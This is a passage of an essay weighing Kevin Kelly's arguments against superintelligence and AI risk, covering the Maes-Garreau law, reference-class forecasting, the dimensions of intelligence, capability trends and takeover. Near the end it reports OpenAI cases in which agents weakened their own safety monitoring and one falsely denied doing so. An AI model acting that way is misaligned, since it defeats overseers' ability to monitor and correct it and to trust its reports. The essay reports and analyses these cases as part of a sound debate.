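Kelly himself once proposed a debunking argument specific enough to test. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on The Technium, he recounts how Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into machines. She found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted this, and compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks's account of her 1993 talk on the subject, the dates matched in every case.

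The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope about other technologies, so Kelly named his law after both. The *Maes-Garreau law* says that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. If people choose their dates this way, the dates are off track in Kahane's sense, because when a forecaster will die has nothing to do with how fast engineers make progress.

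Kelly's evidence for the law was thin. Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly and a researcher gathered all the predictions of the Singularity they could find. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone would live to 100. That is short of the "most" in the law, and a more realistic lifespan could only lower the count.

Critics also objected to the entries in Kelly's chart. It has Bostrom predicting a Singularity in 2004, although he had spread his estimate over the whole twenty-first century and beyond. It gives the single year 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said anything from five to 500 years. The critics asked why the chart left out Alan Turing and several well-known people who expected superintelligence long after their own deaths.

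By 2012 there were better data. Kaj Sotala and others had compiled 257 predictions about AI, and Stuart Armstrong analysed them in *AI timeline predictions*, a post on LessWrong. He found that 95 of them could be read as giving a date for human-level AI. Sotala compared the dates in 37 predictions with each forecaster's expected year of death. Only 6 of the 37, or 16%, fell within five years before or after it, and most were decades away. This is about what chance would produce, since a ten-year band would contain 17% of the gaps if they were spread evenly over sixty years.

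AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a different test on a version of the same data. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would expect it much sooner than younger people, and age would have a strong negative correlation with predicted waiting time. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which means that age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the predictions.

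These results are strong evidence against the idea that people place human-level AI just before their own deaths. They don't refute Kelly's looser claim, which covers any date within the forecaster's lifetime. But a prediction that fits the looser claim is weak evidence of wishful thinking. A 30-year-old with good reasons to expect AI in twenty years would fit it too, and people who think AI is centuries away are less likely to make public predictions.

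AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the Singularity, which could save a person from death, whereas human-level AI alone would not. Even then, the law would be a weak argument against AI risk, because a wish to live for ever can't explain why someone expects a machine to kill them.

Armstrong found a different pattern, which reflects worse on forecasters. More than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and amateurs gave very similar answers, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open. The details are rough because he had to reduce many vague statements to a single year. Still, people who say "in about twenty years" decade after decade are not tracking when AI will arrive. In 2012 this was a good reason to distrust anyone's date, but not to think that AI would never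 come.

### The track record of prophecy

A critic can also count how often similar beliefs have come true, without asking why people hold them. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a LessWrong user called taw does this for the Singularity. The method uses the success rate of a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases, as an estimate. taw puts the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and says that this huge class has a success rate of 0%, as does the class of beliefs in almost omnipotent beings.

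Other critics use the narrower class of claims that a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare for it and perish if we don't. Many arguments for AI safety research can be put in this form, and no earlier claim of this kind has come true.

Defenders reply that AI risk belongs at least as naturally with warnings about new weapons, diseases and invaders. In 1942 a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming without knowing whether they would take ten years or a hundred. In January 2020 a doctor could have warned that a new disease might kill millions. When Spanish ships reached Mexico in 1519, an Aztec who ignored the news because the priests' prophecies had always failed would have been badly mistaken. European conquest may be the best comparison, because small groups with better technology overcame much larger societies. AI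 also resembles a messiah only loosely, since believers know what a messiah wants, while people who fear AI worry that humans will build it without knowing what it will want.

These cases show that some extraordinary warnings come true, but the defenders have chosen only warnings that did. A fair count would also include warnings about superweapons that never worked, outbreaks that died out and invasions that never came. The share that came true would be above zero, but perhaps not by much.

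Yudkowsky mocked this use of reference classes in the comments on taw's post. He put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero too, and called the game "Reference Class Tennis". He thinks reference classes work well for questions like how long Christmas shopping will take, where we have a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he objects that people use the method to cut off further argument. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* gives a historical example. Before anyone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction, a sceptic could have put the idea in the class of "amazing new energy sources" and the physicist Leo Szilard in the class of people who think the fate of the world depends on them. Both classes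 have poor records, but Szilard was right.

Commenters defended the method with their own examples. Every serious recession looks to many people like the end of capitalism, and every shortage of coal, food or oil looks like the end of growth. People who ignored the alarming details and assumed growth would resume have usually been right.

Another commenter, Roko, suggested that reference classes work because things that share visible features often share the hidden ones that decide what happens. This explanation helps more than trading examples. Prophecies about gods fail because no god arrives, whereas forecasts of superintelligence would fail because of some limit on what engineers can build, or because people decided not to build it. So the long record of failed prophecy is weak evidence about machines, but better evidence that people will believe this kind of story without good reason.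 That brings us back to debunking, and to whether believers in AI risk have better reasons than their predecessors did.

A record of no successes also doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, estimates the chance of success after *n* straight failures as 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 1% after a hundred failed prophecies and 0.1% after a thousand. Predictions of human extinction can only have a record of failure, because nobody would be left to record a success.

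The disagreement over classes is older than taw's post. In an October 2005 thread on the extropy-chat mailing list, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant proposed collecting every case in which somebody had predicted an event they called unprecedented, and counting how many of the events happened. Another objected that if the right class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. The objection is fair, but the proposal at least fixes the class before anyone starts counting. It would also let a researcher check whether forecasters whose earlier, smaller predictions had come true did better than the rest.

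## Was Kelly right that the evidence was missing?

The genetic-fallacy reply doesn't address most of Kelly's essay, because his main complaint is that the evidence is missing. His five claims therefore need separate answers, and some of them look different now than they did in April 2017.

### Is "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase?

Kelly argues in The Technium that intelligence has many dimensions and that no one can rank minds along a single line. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Zoologists have no scale for ranking the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

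Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied soon afterwards in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions, but denies that Kelly's conclusion follows. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, and is therefore a better centre fielder than he is, however much running counts relative to throwing.

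Some invented scores out of ten show when this works and when it doesn't.

| Skill | Person | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Memory | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Planning | 4 | 7 | 3 |

AI A beats the person on every skill, so it is smarter however we weight them. AI B loses on planning, so the comparison depends on how much each skill matters for the job. If the three skills count equally, AI B averages 6.7 and the person 5. If planning counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the person wins by 4.3 to 4.1.

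A commenter on Felten's post objected that we know which skills centre field requires and can measure them, but can't do the same for intelligence. That is a good reason to doubt any claim that an AI beats us at everything, since nobody has a full list of the skills involved. The objection matters less for superintelligence, which is defined by performance on tasks, because we can compare performance without knowing which mental abilities produce it.

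The best models of late 2026 still resemble AI B. They prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they need people to steer much of their work. Felten expected a long period like this, in which machines would overtake us in one dimension after another, without a single moment when they became smarter than us.

### Can one mind be good at many things?

Kelly next claims that general-purpose minds don't exist. He says human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive and occupies a corner of the space of possible minds. Engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so an all-round AI would be like a Swiss army knife and do "a bunch of things okay, but none of them very well". A writer for The New Atlantis who doesn't much like Kelly's futurism thought this part of the essay was right.

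The neuroscientist Erik Hoel had made Kelly's principle more explicit, suggesting that mental skills trade off against each other, so that better attention might mean worse memory. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blogger called Kaura points out that in most people these abilities rise and fall together. Many of the brain's limits also come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, thinking uses scarce energy, and cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they would start to misfire at random. Computers have limits too, but there is no reason for those limits to fall at the human level.

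Kelly's engineering maxim is also about the wrong comparison. It implies that a generalist machine will perform worse than specialist machines, but the worry is about how a generalist machine compares with people.

Of Kelly's claims, this one has aged worst. In 2026 companies use the same general models to write software, prove theorems and plan research. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that Google DeepMind had used a team of AI agents, guided by a mathematician, to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. The agents used an internal version of the company's general model Gemini 4.

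Kelly has noticed the change. In *Slop Style*, published on The Technium in late 2026, he admires AI agents that turn scientific papers into music videos. He says the job takes five kinds of expertise: understanding the science, composing music, writing lyrics, choreography and cinematography. He calls it "a job for a superhuman" and expects an AI working alone to make feature films.

Kelly's picture of many specialised minds still has supporters. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, observe that for many applications the best agents are frameworks that divide up the labour, rather than single models. But dividing labour doesn't require different kinds of mind, because a developer can give several copies of one model different jobs.

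### Silicon, cost and the ceiling

Kelly accepts that any computer could carry out the same computation as a brain if it had unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither. He thinks only wet, brain-like tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. He also thinks that the closer engineers came to copying a brain, the less point there would be in doing it, because we can already make a human in nine months.

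He may be right, but a dangerous AI doesn't have to think like a human. Felten writes that it "only needs to outperform us". Kelly's own example of flight supports Felten. Engineers gave up flapping wings for fixed ones, and their planes fly faster than any bird. Kelly calls the alienness of AI its "chief asset", but anyone worried about AI risk would see it as a danger, since we can't predict an alien mind by imagining ourselves in its place.

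The cost of AI is no longer very reassuring either. Kelly now writes on The Technium that the computation needed for a given AI capability halves about every eight months, and that with better chips the cost halves every six or seven months. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 100,000-fold in ten years.

Kelly argues that intelligence is presumably finite, because scientists know of no infinite physical quantity. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asks. But a finite limit can be far above us, as the speed of light is far above a sprinter's speed. A commenter on Kaura's post mentioned a limit that mathematicians have proved, on sorting a list by comparing items two at a time. Sorting a million items in random order takes about 18 million comparisons, however clever the sorter. A person making one comparison a second would need seven months without sleep, and a computer making a billion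 a second would need about a fiftieth of a second, so sharing a limit does not narrow the gap between them.

Kelly doesn't seem to believe that human intelligence is the maximum. His 2017 essay lists possible minds, starting with one like a human mind but faster, which he calls the easiest to imagine. Another entry describes what would be an intelligence explosion, in which a mind can create a greater mind, which can create a yet greater one, and so on.

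### Is AI improving exponentially?

Kelly took exponential growth to mean that AI "doubles in power on some regular interval", and he found "zero evidence" of it. He said only the inputs were growing that way. For general ability, this was close to the truth in 2017. The experts he consulted told him they had no metric for intelligence. Researchers have since built several measures of AI ability, and whether they show exponential growth depends on the scale.

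Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a study for the AI evaluation group METR, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks. They then worked out how long a task, measured by the time people needed, the best AIs could complete with 50% success. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kelly had written that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years. At the rate the study found, task length grows about 35-fold in three years. But a two-hour task is not necessarily twice as hard as a one-hour task, so this is exponential growth in the length of tasks AIs can complete rather than in intelligence.

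The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI, which makes the index, found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was above that trend. Each point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor, so a steady 14 points a year is a straight line on the index but exponential growth in the odds. The percentage of problems solved follows neither pattern. If, to invent a figure, 14 points doubled the odds on some hard test, a model that started with odds of 1 to 4 would solve 20% of the problems, and its successors over the next three years would solve 33%, 50% and 67%. The index can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but not whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

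Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) measures something closer to self-improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Because this advantage is a ratio, doubling has a clear meaning. AI efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the trend covers only about three doublings and eight problems.

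Kelly's claim of "zero evidence" is therefore out of date. But an intelligence explosion also requires the doublings to come faster as AIs take over the research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The next month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

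These statements are compatible if the help from AI is offsetting research problems that keep getting harder. Kurzweil made a similar point to Kelly, saying that each new level takes exponentially more effort. Steady progress may still be unsafe. Kaura concedes Kelly's point about exponential growth but replies that linear or irregular improvement could also be too fast for people to keep track of.

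### How far can thinking get without experiments?

Kelly coined "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). He imagines the world recognising a smarter-than-human AI on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and says "not much" happens the next day. He is attacking a scenario in which the new AI takes hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some by email and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly objects that knowledge comes from experiments, which take time. Cells metabolise at their own pace, and physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He repeated most of this in 2017 and added that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out.

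Protein folding has since become a good test of the argument. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, long before 2045 and without a superintelligence. But DeepMind had trained it on structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the 2008 essay, argues that people often have what they need for a discovery long before they make it. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. A superintelligence could also experiment faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, as one machine that tested 1,536 compounds at once already did. Most importantly, it could choose better experiments, and perhaps learn as much from ten as we would from a thousand.

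How much this helps depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six waiting for three two-year rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the one before. Instant thinking cuts the project to six years. Running more experiments in parallel doesn't shorten it further, but a scientist shrewd enough to skip a round as well would finish in four.

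Mathematics involves almost no waiting, and thinkism works there. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Kelly took his examples from biology and physics, where his argument is stronger.

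In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 American and British scientists how AI had affected their work. On average, the scientists thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. Medicine has the longest waits. That month, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, in a late-stage trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well.

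AI research relies on experiments more than mathematics does and less than medicine does. Kelly is right that building new minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error. But most of those experiments run on computers, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model chose them better than experts did. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could cure ageing in a week, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could quickly improve its successors.

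### What has Kelly changed his mind about?

Kelly still rejects the Singularity, as he told the journalist Peter Leyden in 2025. Leyden reports in *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI* that Kelly expects adoption to lag far behind invention, because people have to reorganise their work around AI before it is much use to them. Kelly also thinks that anything not yet working in a laboratory probably won't be widespread within 25 years, and that AI might speed this up, "but not by much". This is his argument against thinkism again, except that human institutions now slow progress as well as cells.

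Kelly has weakened his claim about dimensions. In 2017 he said that intelligence "is not a single dimension". In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, from August 2026, he asks whether it is one dimension or many and answers, "We don't know that either." He still leans towards many, and in Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly* he suspects that intelligence is a compound of elements nobody has yet identified. But if we don't know how many dimensions intelligence has, we can't know that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

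Kelly's 2017 essay was more sceptical than his earlier writing. In 2008 he thought that a machine smarter than us was probably possible, that it might well emerge by 2045, and that Google would build it.

Kelly has also shifted his view on general intelligence, though the evidence is slight. In a July 2026 note, relayed by RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, he recommends a profile of Moravec and calls Moravec's forecast of artificial general intelligence in 2028 "correct", two years early, but adds that Moravec was both right and wrong. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* quotes Kelly admitting that deep learning, the method behind today's models, "worked much better than anyone predicted". He has not announced that he was wrong about any of the five claims.

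He has also kept using religious language. When asked in *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023) how AI would change people's ideas of God, he said "we are going to be gods ourselves", because we will have created new beings.

### Would superhuman AI mean a takeover?

Felten points out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true. It need not resemble us, run cheaply on a copy of a human brain, or be unlimited. Even the argument against thinkism implies only that a superintelligence would need time.

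Kelly's heresies are a stronger argument against an intelligence explosion. Another commenter on Kaura's post argued that if minds are bundles of specialised parts, developers will improve them part by part, so we should expect many different AIs to spread slowly instead of one suddenly leaping ahead. That would give people more warning, though they could still end up outmatched.

Evidence that AIs are very capable is also not evidence that they will take over. A takeover would require one or more AIs with goals that conflict with ours, some means of acting on those goals, and people who fail to stop them. We can't learn anything about an AI's goals from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so we have to look at how AIs behave. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.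 One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Such cases show that developers don't fully control their agents, but they fall far short of showing that the agents want power.

Kelly's own forecast suggests that people could lose control without any single superhuman machine. In "Swarm Intelligence", an October 2026 post on The Technium, he imagines a world fifty years from now run by countless small AIs that depend on one another, which he finds more likely than the one huge AI most people expect. He writes that no company or government will be able to control the whole, that there will often be nobody to blame for its mistakes, and that people will have to tend it like a garden. In August he had written that engineers were still trying to align AIs by "unscientific trial and error", and that doing it properly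 may need a theory of intelligence that nobody has.
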